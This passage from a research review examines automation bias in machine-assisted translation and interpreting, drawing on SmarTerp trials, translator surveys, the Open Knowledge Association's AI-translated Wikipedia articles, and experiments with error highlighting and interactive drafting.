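Everyone in Frittella's tests worked with the tool, so one can only guess which of the missing items the interpreters would have rendered unaided. They would probably have rendered "minister", but an interpreter who hears an unfamiliar metal like "dysprosium" between two others may well omit it even without a tool.

The missing number in the gas forecast is an intermediate case. In the research that Desmet and colleagues reviewed in 2018, unaided professionals got up to about 43% of numbers wrong. At that rate, there would be about an 8% chance of seven or more interpreters out of ten getting this number wrong. But the sentence contained five figures in quick succession, and the normal error rate for such a sentence could easily be 60%, which would make seven failures out of ten unremarkable.

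Comparing the two tests gives somewhat better evidence, since both groups interpreted the same speech. In the pilot, the display had an error or gap in five passages. Interpreters in the main study did better on four of these, by 13 to 34 percentage points, and worse on the fifth, the greeting, where the job titles were still missing. They did better on only one of the seven passages that had no such problem in the pilot. This suggests that the faulty display made the pilot interpreters somewhat less accurate. However, the main study also had different interpreters, a new speaker and a clearer screen layout. The comparison is also between a faulty display and a better one, so the pilot interpreters might have done just as badly with no display.

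*The digital boothmate in an educational setting* (Russo, Torresi and Amato, 2025) compares interpreting with and without SmarTerp. In each of two sessions, two weeks apart, 24 master's students in Forlì interpreted one speech without the tool and another with it, working between Italian and either English or Spanish. With SmarTerp, they rendered more names, terms and numbers correctly, left out fewer (p = 0.002) and made fewer serious errors (p < 0.0001). They also rendered whole sentences better, which suggests that they were not gaining terms at the expense of meaning. These results are a useful counterweight to Frittella's list of failures, which alone could suggest that the tool does more harm than good.

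The students always worked without the tool first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. Olalla-Soler, Spinolo and Muñoz Martín (2023) explain in *Under Pressure?* that the unfinished software made it impossible to vary the order. They measured the heart rates of 12 students in the same project and found no significant effect of the tool on stress. They also point out that nobody can be sure whether a student took a correct term from the screen or already knew it.

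An experiment can avoid the problem of order by testing everyone at the start and then dividing them into groups. In *Interpreters in the loop*, Du and Muñoz Martín (2025) did this with 22 Chinese trainees. Some then used InterpretBank, while the others kept their glossaries in Excel.

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would not show whether SmarTerp makes interpreters miss a number that it fails to display. Before the Forlì experiment, the developers had trained its speech recognition on the speeches themselves so that it would identify the prepared items accurately. Russo and colleagues mention over-reliance but do not separate out cases in which the tool was wrong or showed nothing. To find out whether the tool causes such omissions, researchers would have to play the gas forecast to some interpreters with the number missing from the screen, and to others with no tool.

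### SmarTerp at a patent hearing

In real meetings, speech recognition software has to handle people who talk fast, interrupt each other and quote from documents. *How usable are CAI tools in professional interpreting settings?* (Frittella, Prandi and Rodríguez, 2025) reports a trial of SmarTerp at a European Patent Office hearing, where the parties argued in French, German and English. Six experienced interpreters, working from home, interpreted the hearing in "dummy booths", where no participant could hear them. The researchers considered the stakes too high to try the tool on a real audience.

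Each interpreter had prepared a glossary for the tool, but the developers had not adapted its speech recognition to patent language. The resulting errors were often obvious. At one point, the screen showed "claim 1" in German, immediately followed by "claim 1,000,000". When a French speaker said *avoir recours* ("to resort to"), the tool offered the legal term "appeal", another meaning of *recours*. It displayed easy items such as "patent" and "claim 3", but often gave no help with the long patent and application numbers that the interpreters found hardest.

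The interpreters at the hearing reacted very differently from those in the earlier tests. They gave their worst ratings to dependability and the effect on stress, whereas most interpreters in Frittella's main study had rated the tool as dependable. Some consulted only the column they had found useful, and others ignored the tool when its suggestions did not fit. One who had tried such a tool before said, "I have learnt that you have to look away from the tool." Five of the six also used other aids, such as notepads, dictionaries or their own digital glossaries.

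This fits the finding that continuous faults discourage people from relying on a machine. In the laboratory, the display was nearly always right, so interpreters had good reason to depend on it and little practice in doubting it. At the hearing, the tool's errors soon gave them reason to doubt it. But the hearing also differed in its speakers, subject and languages, so the errors may not explain the whole change in attitude.

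The hearing was confidential, so the researchers recorded neither the interpreting nor the tool's output. Nobody knows how many of the tool's errors the interpreters repeated, or how many correct terms they missed by looking away from it. The interpreters' own accounts of their vigilance cannot answer these questions, because some interpreters in the pilot had praised the tool for passages they got badly wrong.

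Two of the researchers had worked on SmarTerp. One of them, Susana Rodríguez, is from the company and set up the sessions, but took no part in designing the study or analysing the data. Because the results were critical of the tool, there is little reason to suspect that these ties biased the study in its favour. Still, after the hearing, three of the six interpreters were more willing than before to use such a tool in future, and two were less willing.

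## Surveys, interviews and deployed work: trust, time and pay

Translators generally say that they use machine translation when it helps them, and many feel in control of their tools, but these answers don't show how many of the machine's errors they miss. Records of real work can have the same gap. For example, one project has published 10,000 AI-assisted translations on Wikipedia, and its figures cover what translators corrected but not the errors they missed.

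### Why translators use machine translation or refuse it

In 2018, Patrick Cadwell, Sharon O'Brien and Carlos Teixeira reported on focus groups with two sets of professional translators. Leal-Wyss, Lothian and colleagues (2026) summarise the translators' reasons for and against using machine translation in *All those in favour will please say yea*. The reasons for using it were speed, good results and new ideas. The reasons against were poor results with certain texts and languages, and the fear that it would harm the translator's own abilities.

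These are mostly reasons for using the tool or leaving it alone, not for accepting or rejecting a particular suggestion.

Leal-Wyss and colleagues studied translators at the Canadian Parliament, who can choose whether to use Hawkeye, a machine translation system trained on parliamentary texts. They analysed questionnaires from 35 translators and interviewed ten. Of the 24 who explained why they used Hawkeye, 22 called it a starting point or source of inspiration. Only 11 said it helped them work faster, and six said it reduced mental effort. One interviewee said it sometimes suggests "beautiful words I wouldn't have thought of myself".

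The literary translators in Guerberof-Arenas and Toral's experiment complained of much the same influence. A ready-made phrase may be more welcome to someone translating a debate overnight than to someone translating Vonnegut.

Personal taste also affects who uses the tool. Sixteen of the 35 translators preferred translating from scratch, and only three of them used Hawkeye regularly. Training in machine translation made no clear difference. Of the 28 translators who had received it, 11 were regular users, compared with four of the seven who had not.

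The system's logs are more informative than opinions about it because they record what people did. Translators requested a draft for 16% of texts in May 2023 and about 58% by December 2024. Texts translated with Hawkeye also needed less revision than the others. This may mean they were better, but translators chose which texts to use it for, and a reviser can also miss an error that the translator missed in a fluent sentence.

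### Trust and the quality of the result

*Pre-task perceptions of MT influence quality and productivity* (Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien, 2024) found that, among 11 professional legal translators working from English into Spanish, those who trusted machine translation more delivered better texts. This is the opposite of what you would expect if trust led to over-reliance. The translators answered questions about their experience and attitudes, then post-edited contracts in 13 sessions of 45 minutes. An experienced reviewer scored the results from 1 to 4 for adequacy (whether the meaning is right) and for fluency.

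The table shows the correlations between the answers and the results. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none.

| Before the task | Adequacy | Fluency | Words per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts post-editing | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Sees machine translation as a threat | −0.58 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| Likes post-editing | −0.31 | −0.21 | 0.43 |
| Has more experience of post-editing | 0.21 | 0.12 | −0.22 |

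"Trust" here meant translators' confidence that post-editing would help them deliver a professional job, which includes confidence in their own corrections. Good translators may trust the process because they expect to catch the errors. Their skill would then explain both the trust and the quality, and making other translators more trusting would not improve their work. The paper's title uses the word "influence", but a correlation does not show that trust affected quality.

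The correlations are also less certain than their reported p-values suggest. Those p-values fit a calculation that treats all 143 texts (11 translators × 13) as independent tests, but there were only 11 sets of attitudes, one per translator. With 11 independent observations, a correlation of 0.58 would have a p-value of about 0.01, while one of 0.31 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2).

This uncertainty affects the most interesting row for automation bias. Translators who liked post-editing worked faster and produced slightly worse texts, as we would expect if they checked less. Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien conclude that positive attitudes went with better quality, but liking post-editing did not. However, a sample of 11 people is too small to show that enjoying post-editing makes translators careless.

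An over-reliance rate cannot be calculated from the study because nobody recorded which of the machine's errors went uncorrected. The study does give some reason to doubt that distrust protects translators from error.

### Control over the tools

Jiménez Crespo (2024), in *Exploring professional translators’ attitudes towards control and autonomy*, surveyed 41 translators in the United States in May 2024. They answered on scales from 0 to 100, with these averages:

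| Question | Average |
|---|---|
| Can choose tools or turn them on and off to suit the task | 81 |
| Overall control over the technology they use | 76 |
| Autonomy in how they use technology | 73 |
| Would like more control | 67 |
| Use tools because clients, agencies or managers require it | 48 |
| Expect to control AI in their future work | 47 |

Individual ratings varied widely. One person rated their autonomy at 9, while others rated theirs at 100. The 48 is an average position on a slider, so it does not mean that 48% of translators had to use a tool. In a larger survey that Jiménez Crespo cites, about 17% of those who used machine translation said they were required to.

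Control in this survey mainly means the freedom to decide which tools to use and when, which is only part of meaningful control. The hypothetical translator who let through six of ten wrong terms could still have truthfully answered 100.

### Errors that nobody can report

Translators can report only the errors they noticed. Suppose two translators each receive a draft with 20 errors, and one catches 18 while the other catches 8. Both can truthfully say they corrected every error they saw. The less careful one may even think better of the machine, having noticed fewer of its errors.

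At the Canadian Parliament, Leal-Wyss and colleagues asked the 26 translators who had tried Hawkeye how often it made critical errors. Two answered "sometimes" and nobody answered "often". Such errors may be rare in a system trained on parliamentary texts, but translators who regularly missed them would give the same answers.

Survey answers can be unreliable even on simple factual questions. Of the 34 translators who answered, 21 said they had never worked in post-editing, although most of the group used machine translation for parliamentary texts. Some were unsure what "post-editing" covered, and others saw machine translation as an aid that did not change the nature of their job. A survey about how carefully people "post-edit" could easily miss many of those who do it.

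People also misjudge their own checking, as the pilots in the engine-fire experiment and some of the SmarTerp interpreters did. Self-reports are still useful for learning why someone avoids a tool, whether a client imposes it, or whether a deadline leaves time to look things up. But to find out whether a translator relies too much on the machine, a researcher needs a list of its errors compiled by someone other than the translator.

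### AI-assisted translation on Wikipedia

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. Its founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reviews the project in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026). Over three years, 80 translators published 10,000 articles. They choose an article, generate a draft, check its facts and citations, and publish it under their own accounts. Some are university students and others translate alongside other work, so their results may not apply to trained professionals.

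In late 2025, OKA compared the AI drafts of 119 articles with the published versions. The articles covered ten language pairs and took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. The translators changed 27% of the AI's text. Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems the AI had introduced and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article. Between 5% and 6% of errors altered the meaning. Zimmermann concludes that nobody should publish such drafts without review, and the figures support this.

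Wikipedia's volunteer editors then found that some of OKA's published articles contained invented or unsupported material. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, cited a specific page of a book for the family's origins, but the editor Ilyas Lebleu found that the page did not mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. In the article on the 1879 French Senate election, whole paragraphs cited unrelated sources.

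The editors decided to block any OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months and then adds more content that fails verification, instead of banning OKA's translators altogether. Other editors can delete what a blocked translator added unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. In late March 2026, Wikipedia banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, but IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) notes that AI translation is still allowed under human oversight. This exception depends on the kind of checking that some OKA translators had failed to do.

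Zimmermann accepts that some citations were fabricated and that some translators "clearly hadn't read their own output", but attributes the most serious case to a translator who added an irrelevant citation and material that was not in the source article. In Zimmermann's view, this was a bad editorial decision that the AI draft made easier to miss.

Whether these errors show automation bias depends on which account is right. A translator who publishes a model's invented citation without looking it up makes a commission error, but one who adds a false claim on their own initiative does not, even with an AI draft open. Poor language skills may also explain some of the errors, since the editors complained that many of the translators clearly had very poor English. A translator who cannot see that a sentence is wrong would also have missed the error in a colleague's translation. The published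 accounts do not break down the bad articles by cause.

Zimmermann also argues that the problem was small, because editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles (fewer than 100) for issues of this sort. But that figure includes only articles that somebody checked closely enough to find a problem, and detecting an invented citation requires looking up the cited book. Lebleu's spot check is no better as an estimate of the overall rate, because it covered only a few articles that were not randomly chosen.

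Checking a random sample would settle this with fairly little work. If reviewers checked every citation in 300 randomly chosen articles and found no serious problem, OKA could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its articles had one.

### Corrections made and errors missed

The 119-article study looks like a measure of how well people check AI translations. What it measures is how much they changed. Suppose that translators correct 74 errors that the AI introduced. How well they did depends on how many there were:

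| AI errors in the draft | Corrected | Missed | Over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 74 | 6 | 7.5% |
| 100 | 74 | 26 | 26% |
| 148 | 74 | 74 | 50% |

OKA's records would look the same in all three cases. The last row would match the students in Geneva. The share of text changed, 27%, doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the unchanged 73% may include both good sentences and errors that nobody saw.

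The share of errors that altered the meaning is also hard to interpret because the study tracked corrections, so the 5% to 6% presumably describes only errors that translators found. If errors of meaning are harder to spot than clumsy wording, they make up a larger share of the errors left in the text. In a hypothetical case, translators correct 1,000 errors, of which 55 alter the meaning. If they catch 90% of the other errors but only half of those that alter the meaning, they miss 105 and 55 respectively. Errors of meaning would then be about a third of the errors left in the text, compared with 5.5% of the corrections.

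OKA could fill this gap with the material it already has. Independent reviewers could mark the errors in some of the 119 drafts without seeing the corrections, then check which errors are still in the published articles. Volkart and colleagues did this on a small scale.

After the dispute, OKA began requiring translators to leave out any sentence whose claims they have not checked against a cited source. This should stop invented citations if translators follow the rule. OKA is also testing a second language model that compares the translation with the original and flags discrepancies. Zimmermann told 404 Media that initial findings suggested this was "highly effective", but gave no detection rate. Such a model might well detect an added paragraph, but it could also lead to omission errors, in which people miss problems because the model did not flag them. Zimmermann says the model is meant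 to complement manual review, not replace it.

### Deadlines, rates and imposed tools

Translators often say that short deadlines and low rates stop them from checking properly. This is plausible, since people in aviation experiments cross-checked less under time pressure. But most of the evidence from translation work is complaints, recommendations and individual cases, which can indicate that a problem may exist but can't establish how large it is.

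Our Languages' *Behind the scenes at Parliamentary Debates* describes a team of about 40 translators and revisers at the Canadian Parliament who face around 100,000 words on an average Tuesday, with both language versions due by 6 a.m. the next day. That is 2,500 words each if shared equally, and more for the translators because some of the team revise instead. A study could compare how many changes translators make to Hawkeye's drafts on quiet and busy nights. If the drafts were equally good on both, fewer changes on busy nights would suggest less checking.

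The Wikipedia case links haste with errors more directly. Zimmermann told 404 Media that some of the problematic cases involved unusually high output for the time spent. You would expect this if those translators had skipped the checking, but OKA looked at these cases after the trouble began, and other translators may have worked just as fast without causing problems.

404 Media also found an OKA job advertisement that offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for full-time work. OKA expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. At 40 hours a week, that leaves two to eight hours for each article, less than the average of nine in OKA's study. The articles in the study may have been longer, and the advertisement seems to be old, as it mentions only 1,500 published articles. Still, the work in the study may have been slower and more careful than OKA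 once expected.

Zimmermann says that OKA pays by the hour, sets no quotas and does not reward volume. If so, hourly pay was not enough to ensure careful checking, though it does remove the incentive to skim that per-word pay creates. For example, a translator paid 5 euro cents a word might post-edit 600 words an hour with proper checking or 1,200 by skimming. Skimming would raise their income from €30 to €60 an hour, and they would lose nothing unless the client noticed the errors.

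Some clients base the rate on edit distance, a measure of how much the post-editor changed. This can be worse for checking. A translator may spend five minutes in a legal dictionary confirming that *contrepartie* is right, but the sentence counts as unchanged and earns the lowest rate, less than if the translator had rewritten it needlessly. *The use of machine translation in human translation workflows*, which draws on interviews and a discussion event in Bristol, recommends that clients never use edit distance as the only basis for pay. It also warns against secretive tracking of translators' time and keystrokes. These recommendations make sense, but they don't measure how many errors translators miss under each system.

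Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien removed most of these pressures by paying the translators €20 an hour and telling them that they did not have to finish the text. Their results may not hold for translators who are paid by the word and work to a deadline.

Translators make similar complaints about imposed tools. *Why do many translators resist post-editing?* describes large agencies that want to limit translators to post-editing, and the fear, discomfort and resistance this causes. In Jiménez Crespo's survey, more experienced translators reported somewhat less pressure to use particular tools (r = −0.33), perhaps because they can afford to turn down clients. If so, beginners would have the least choice about using a tool, and probably the least knowledge to catch its errors.

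Rossi and Chevrot's survey of translators at the European Commission found that the translators' sense of control and their fear of machine translation helped to predict whether they accepted it. But accepting the technology is different from accepting its errors. A translator who resents an imposed tool might check every word out of suspicion, or might stop caring and let the draft through unchecked. An agency could find out which happens by letting a random half of its translators switch off the machine draft, requiring the other half to use it, and counting the errors left in both groups' texts.

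## Error highlights, correction suggestions and interactive drafting: what interface trials found

In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional translators post-edited machine drafts in which researchers had planted serious errors. They fixed 62.5% of these errors without highlighting and 90.6% with the errors highlighted in colour. This is some of the most direct evidence that an interface can help translators catch a machine's errors. However, the results somewhat overstate the benefit of automatic highlighting, because the model missed about a third of the planted errors and the researchers highlighted those by hand.

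Many other trials of translation software measure how fast people work and whether they like the tool, but not which errors they catch. The main recent trial of interactive drafting, where the machine completes text the translator begins, is one of them.

### How quality estimation marks words

Quality estimation can score a whole sentence or mark individual words. A sentence score helps a translator decide whether to post-edit the draft or start from scratch. *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (Liu, Dai and Li, 2025) tested such scores on students. According to van Tellingen and colleagues' summary, the scores made the students faster only on sentences where the draft was already good, and inaccurate estimates confused them.

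A low score does not show which word is wrong. To mark words, a model uses the source sentence and the draft to estimate the probability that each word is an error. The software then highlights words whose probability exceeds a threshold, often 50%. If a model gives *considération* a 40% chance of being wrong, the word stays unmarked at that threshold. Lowering the threshold to 30% would highlight it, along with many correct words.

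The trials below used three methods to find suspicious words. The first is xCOMET, a model trained on translations in which people had marked the errors and their severity. The second needs no such examples because it uses the translation system's uncertainty. It runs the system ten times on the same sentence, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and marks the words whose probability varies most between runs. The third uses a language model to correct the draft and marks whatever the model changes.

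None of these methods, as tested in the trials, used a client's termbase, so a model could reasonably leave "haloalkane" unmarked even if the client insists on "alkyl halide".

### Eight translators and 16 planted errors

Van Tellingen and colleagues recruited full-time freelancers who translate from English into Dutch, most with more than ten years' experience. Each post-edited eight texts of about 200 words, half news and half biomedical. The language model xTower had produced the drafts. The researchers planted two serious errors in each draft, such as a reversed negation, a mistranslation or an omission.

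Each translator worked on two texts in each of four conditions. The first had no highlights. In the second, xCOMET highlighted minor errors in yellow and major ones in orange. In the third, xTower corrected its own draft using xCOMET's marks, and the software highlighted the words xTower had changed. The fourth added xTower's corrections to these highlights. A correction appeared when the translator moved the mouse over a highlight, and one click replaced the highlighted text with it.

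| | No highlights | xCOMET highlights | Highlights from corrections | Highlights with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| Highlights edited, or suggestions accepted | – | 48% | 53% | 49% |
| Usefulness, out of 5 | – | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The paper's counts do not match its percentages. It reports that translators fixed 80, 125, 125 and 121 of 128 errors in the four conditions, but 125 out of 128 would be 98%. Eight translators each worked on two texts per condition, with two errors per text, so each condition had 32 errors. The percentages fit 20, 29, 29 and 27 errors fixed out of 32. The paper also mentions seven missed errors in the last condition, but its figure of 84.4% implies five. If seven is right, the figure should be 78%.

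Fixing nine more errors out of 32 is a large improvement, but the result comes from only eight people and 16 different errors. Going by the percentages, highlights alone and highlights with suggestions differed by only two errors, which could easily be chance.

Without highlights, the over-reliance rate was 37.5%. Nobody translated these texts from scratch for comparison, but an experienced translator working without AI would rarely turn "no difference" into "a difference". Missing such an error is therefore closer to automation bias in the strict sense than leaving in terminology errors, as students do.

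Highlights did not make the translators faster (p = 0.53) or improve the overall quality of their texts (p = 0.65), which one experienced translator scored out of 100. This is consistent with the result for planted errors. Nine extra fixes across 16 edited texts is about one for every two texts, which could matter a great deal to a patient but hardly changes a score averaged over every sentence.

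Most of the translators did not notice the benefit. Five of the eight thought the highlights made no difference to the errors they spotted, and three said the highlights slowed them down, mainly because they had to deal with wrong ones. Seven said the correction suggestions helped them detect errors, and six thought the suggestions made them faster. A software company relying on these interviews would choose the suggestions, even though the translators fixed no more planted errors with them than with plain highlights.

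### How many errors the model's own highlights would catch

xCOMET marked 11 of the 16 planted errors, and xTower's corrections marked 10. The researchers added the missing marks themselves because they wanted to test whether highlights help translators see errors. This is a reasonable approach, but a translator who buys the software gets only the model's marks.

We can estimate what would have happened without the added marks by assuming that translators catch unmarked errors as often as they do with no highlights at all:

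| | Share of planted errors | Fixed | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by xCOMET | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 90.6% | 62.3% |
| Not marked | 5 of 16 (31.25%) | 62.5% | 19.5% |
| All | 16 of 16 | | about 82% |

The same calculation for xTower's marks gives 80%. Either figure would still be a clear improvement on 62.5%.

The estimate falls if translators stop checking unmarked text, which is how omission errors arise. If they caught unmarked errors only half as often as before, they would catch 72% of all errors. If they caught no unmarked errors, they would catch 62%, about the same as with no highlights. On these numbers, xCOMET's highlights would do little harm overall even in the worst case, although translators would miss different errors.

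Whether highlights help translators catch more errors depends on how many errors the model finds. If a model marked only 40% of serious errors, and translators caught half as many of the unmarked ones as they would without highlights, they would catch 55% of serious errors in total, which is fewer than with no highlights.

The 82% figure is uncertain for other reasons too. Errors that a model misses may also be harder for people to find, and translators might take highlights less seriously if the highlights missed a third of the serious errors. The marks that the researchers added may also have stood out unusually well. The researchers labelled these marks as major errors, which the software shows in orange, whereas the highlights from xTower's corrections were all yellow. If the added marks kept their colour in that condition, they were the only orange ones on the screen.

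### Highlights from models and from other translators

A larger trial used the models' highlights unaltered. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professionals post-edit biomedical abstracts and social media posts translated from English into Italian or Dutch. Each translator worked in only one condition, with six translators per condition, three for each language. The researchers planted 13 serious errors before the models produced their highlights.

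Some translators saw highlights from xCOMET, others saw highlights based on the translation system's uncertainty, and a third group saw highlights based on human edits. For the third group, three other professionals per language had post-edited the same drafts, and the researchers highlighted the words that at least two of them had changed. These highlights were meant to show the best a model could achieve.

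| | No highlights | Human edits | xCOMET | System's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | 65% | 62% | 100% |
| Planted errors fixed | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| All errors left, Italian | 98 | 44 | 99 | 119 |
| All errors left, Dutch | 101 | 120 | 134 | 84 |

The last two rows are averages per translator in a sample of 148 segments. The Italian drafts of these segments contained 150 errors, and the Dutch drafts contained 134.

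All three kinds of highlight raised the correction rate for planted errors by 16 to 19 percentage points. The estimate for van Tellingen's trial implies a similar gain, from 62.5% to about 82%. With six people per condition, a couple of careful translators could account for part of the difference, but the similar results across trials make the effect more believable.

*QE4PE* also provides limited evidence on whether translators miss more errors where nothing is highlighted. xCOMET left three of the planted errors unmarked in both languages. Translators with its highlights fixed 36% of these, while those without highlights fixed 39%. For the six errors that xCOMET marked in both languages, the figures were 78% and 61%. So the highlights seem to have helped with the errors they covered without doing much harm elsewhere. But only three unmarked errors were compared, and the results differed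 between them. Everyone without highlights removed an invented addition to the text, while only half of those with xCOMET's highlights did. The group with highlights more often fixed the other two errors, which were wrong acronyms.

Marking every error did not lead translators to fix more of them. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, yet people who used it fixed 60%, the same share as those who used xCOMET. One planted error removed the negation from a sentence saying that there were no significant differences. Three of the six translators without highlights restored it, compared with two of the six who saw it highlighted by the uncertainty method. The highlight showed translators where to look but not what was wrong, and "significant differences" is correct Dutch.

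The highlights may have had less effect because many of them were false alarms. Translators edited only 20% to 25% of the text that the uncertainty method marked, compared with about half of the highlights in van Tellingen's trial. The first figure is a share of characters and the second is a share of whole highlights, but the gap is wide.

Highlights helped most with errors that nobody found without them. None of the six translators without highlights corrected any of three wrong acronyms, while between a quarter and 58% of those with highlights did, depending on the acronym and the type of highlight. The 58% figure includes an acronym that the human-based highlights had not marked in either language. A second wrong acronym in the same sentence was highlighted in Dutch, which may have led the translators to check both, or this group may have been more careful.

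The effect on all other errors is much less clear. Highlights from human edits more than halved the errors left in the Italian texts, but the Dutch translators who had them left slightly more errors than those with no highlights. The Italian translators edited more than twice as much text when they had highlights, and the Dutch edited about a third less. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part. With three translators per condition in each language, personal habits could also produce this pattern.

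No type of highlight made translators consistently faster. The researchers later had the same people work without highlights. Of those who had used highlights, two thirds had been slower with them on biomedical texts, and two thirds had been faster with them on social media posts. Biomedical terms take time to look up, whereas a clumsy phrase in a social media post is quick to rewrite.

Most translators said that the highlights had neither influenced their editing nor helped them find errors. Most of those in van Tellingen's trial also thought that the highlights had not helped them find errors, though five of the eight thought that the highlights had influenced their editing. Some translators in *QE4PE* noticed that the highlights missed errors, so they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence. By their own account, their response was the opposite of automation bias.

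### The claim that highlights need an F1 score of 80%

In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) concluded that highlights help post-editors only if the quality estimation model has an F1 score of at least 80%, a threshold that is often cited. The best models at the time reached 60% to 63%.

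The F1 score combines precision (here, the share of marked words that are really wrong) and recall (the share of wrong words that are marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a draft contains 30 wrong words. One model marks 45 words, including all 30, so the translator wastes time on 15 correct words. Another marks only 20, all of them wrong, and leaves ten errors unmarked. Both models have an F1 score of 80%, even though the second is more likely to cause omission errors.

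Shenoy and colleagues had 16 professional translators and one student post-edit German translations of Wikipedia sentences with error highlights. The highlights had an F1 score of 63.5%, 75%, 85% or 95%. A real model produced the 63.5% set, and the researchers made the others by changing some of the correct labels to wrong ones. Participants rated the highlights' helpfulness from 1 to 9, with averages of 1.5, 3.25, 7 and 8 in order of increasing accuracy. With more accurate highlights, they also worked faster and produced translations closer to a reference translation.

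The researchers did not test 80%, which is halfway between the last level participants found unhelpful and the first they found helpful. They also had no condition without highlights, so the trial shows that accurate highlights are better than inaccurate ones, but not whether inaccurate ones are worse than none.

The quality result is also partly circular. Better simulated highlights more precisely marked the words that differed from the reference, so anyone who followed them would end up closer to it. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call for human evaluation. They planted no errors, so the threshold applies only to speed and perceived helpfulness.

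*QE4PE* gives two reasons to doubt the threshold. Highlights from real models helped translators fix more of the planted errors, although their F1 scores were between 17% and 34% when measured against translators' edits. Even highlights taken from other professionals' edits scored only 28% to 46%. These scores are calculated by character and the 2021 scores by word, so they are not directly comparable, but translators disagree so much about what needs changing that no model could reliably predict a particular translator's edits. A developer who wants to reduce automation bias would learn more from the model's recall on serious errors and its number of false alarms than from its F1 score.

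The 2021 trial also compared plain red and green words with shades meant to show how certain the model was. Participants preferred the shades at the two higher levels of accuracy. But the researchers had chosen the shades for these levels at random within the red and green ranges, so they gave no more information than the plain colours did.

### Correction suggestions

A highlight leaves the translator to work out what is wrong, while a correction suggestion also proposes a replacement. The translators in van Tellingen's trial preferred correction suggestions. When a highlight was mistaken, they could treat the suggestion as an optional change of style instead of searching for a nonexistent error.

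Like the translation, the suggestion is machine output and can be wrong. For example, the software might correctly mark *considération* but then offer *rémunération* (remuneration), which looks more natural in a contract. A translator who accepted it would make a second commission error while fixing the first. In the trial, individual translators accepted between 27% and 77% of the suggestions. Van Tellingen and colleagues do not report how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong, so their results do not give a rate of over-reliance on suggestions.

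Other trials of suggestions focus on speed. *IntelliCAT* (Lee, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) combined word marks with up to five alternative wordings for any phrase the user selects. Nine people who had studied German finished a short document in an average of 556 seconds, 19.2% less than the 688 seconds for plain post-editing. They rated the tool's usability very high, at 88.6 out of 100, and eight of them found the marks useful for proofreading.

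Some of the time saved probably came from automatic formatting rather than from the suggestions. Each document contained about 20 pieces of formatting, such as bold text and footnotes, which *IntelliCAT* transferred automatically but people doing plain post-editing had to add by hand. The user study did not measure whether participants caught more errors.

*CHORUS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents separate suggestions for accuracy, terminology, style and four other aspects of quality. The idea came partly from interviews with six professionals. One complained that because a chatbot rewrites the whole sentence at once, they couldn't tell whether it had corrected a term or only changed the style, and had to recheck everything. A translator who sees that a suggestion concerns terminology at least knows to check the termbase.

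In the main trial, 30 licensed English–Chinese translators took 33.8% less time with this system than with an ordinary chat interface. The comparison does not show whether the system is faster than plain post-editing. Wang and colleagues also report better translations, but they measured quality with automatic metrics. One of these counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference, so a translation that wrongly omits "not" can still score well. The metrics therefore cannot show whether the translators judged the suggestions well.

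### Interactive drafting

In interactive drafting, the translator builds the sentence while the software keeps suggesting how to continue. In Lilt, a commercial tool, the translator can accept a proposed translation one word at a time with a keyboard shortcut. If the translator types something else, the rest of the proposal changes to fit. For example, replacing *considération* with *contrepartie* produces a new ending for the sentence with the right gender and agreement.

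Interactive drafting might reduce automation bias, because the translator has to act on each word instead of intervening only when something looks wrong. But the translator still sees the AI's proposal before deciding, and pressing a key to accept the next word could become as automatic as reading past it.

Briva-Iglesias (2025), in *Human-centered, augmented machine translation*, compared the two ways of working over two weeks. The study appears to use the same 11 legal translators and 13 sessions as Briva-Iglesias and O'Brien's work on trust. Each translator used interactive drafting in ten sessions and ordinary post-editing in three. The results from the three days on which translators did both were:

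| | Ordinary post-editing | Interactive drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 1,359 | 1,579 |
| User experience, from −3 to 3 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| Fluency, out of 4 | 3.87 | 3.89 |
| Adequacy, out of 4 | 3.74 | 3.76 |

The translators were 16% faster with interactive drafting and liked it better. Their speed rose with practice, from about 1,300 words an hour in the first session to nearly 1,800 in the last. The difference in fluency was statistically significant but too small to matter to a reader, and the difference in adequacy could be due to chance (p = 0.40).

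These speeds are better than those in the earlier trials that Briva-Iglesias reviews. In the first user tests of TransType, a system from around 2000, translators were up to 35% slower than when they typed without help, yet they believed they were faster. In a 2009 trial of another system, ordinary post-editing was 39% faster, but participants preferred the interactive version. Older translation systems made worse proposals and responded more slowly, which probably explains much of the change.

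The 2025 study did not plant errors or count how many of the machine's errors each method left in the text. Adequacy scores are a poor substitute for such a count. The raw machine translation had already scored 3.4 out of 4 in a preliminary evaluation, and both methods brought the finished texts close to the maximum. One reversed obligation in a 1,100-word contract could be disastrous for the client and still make almost no difference to the average score. Interactive drafting did well on speed and translators liked it, but the trial does not show whether it makes them better or worse at catching errors.

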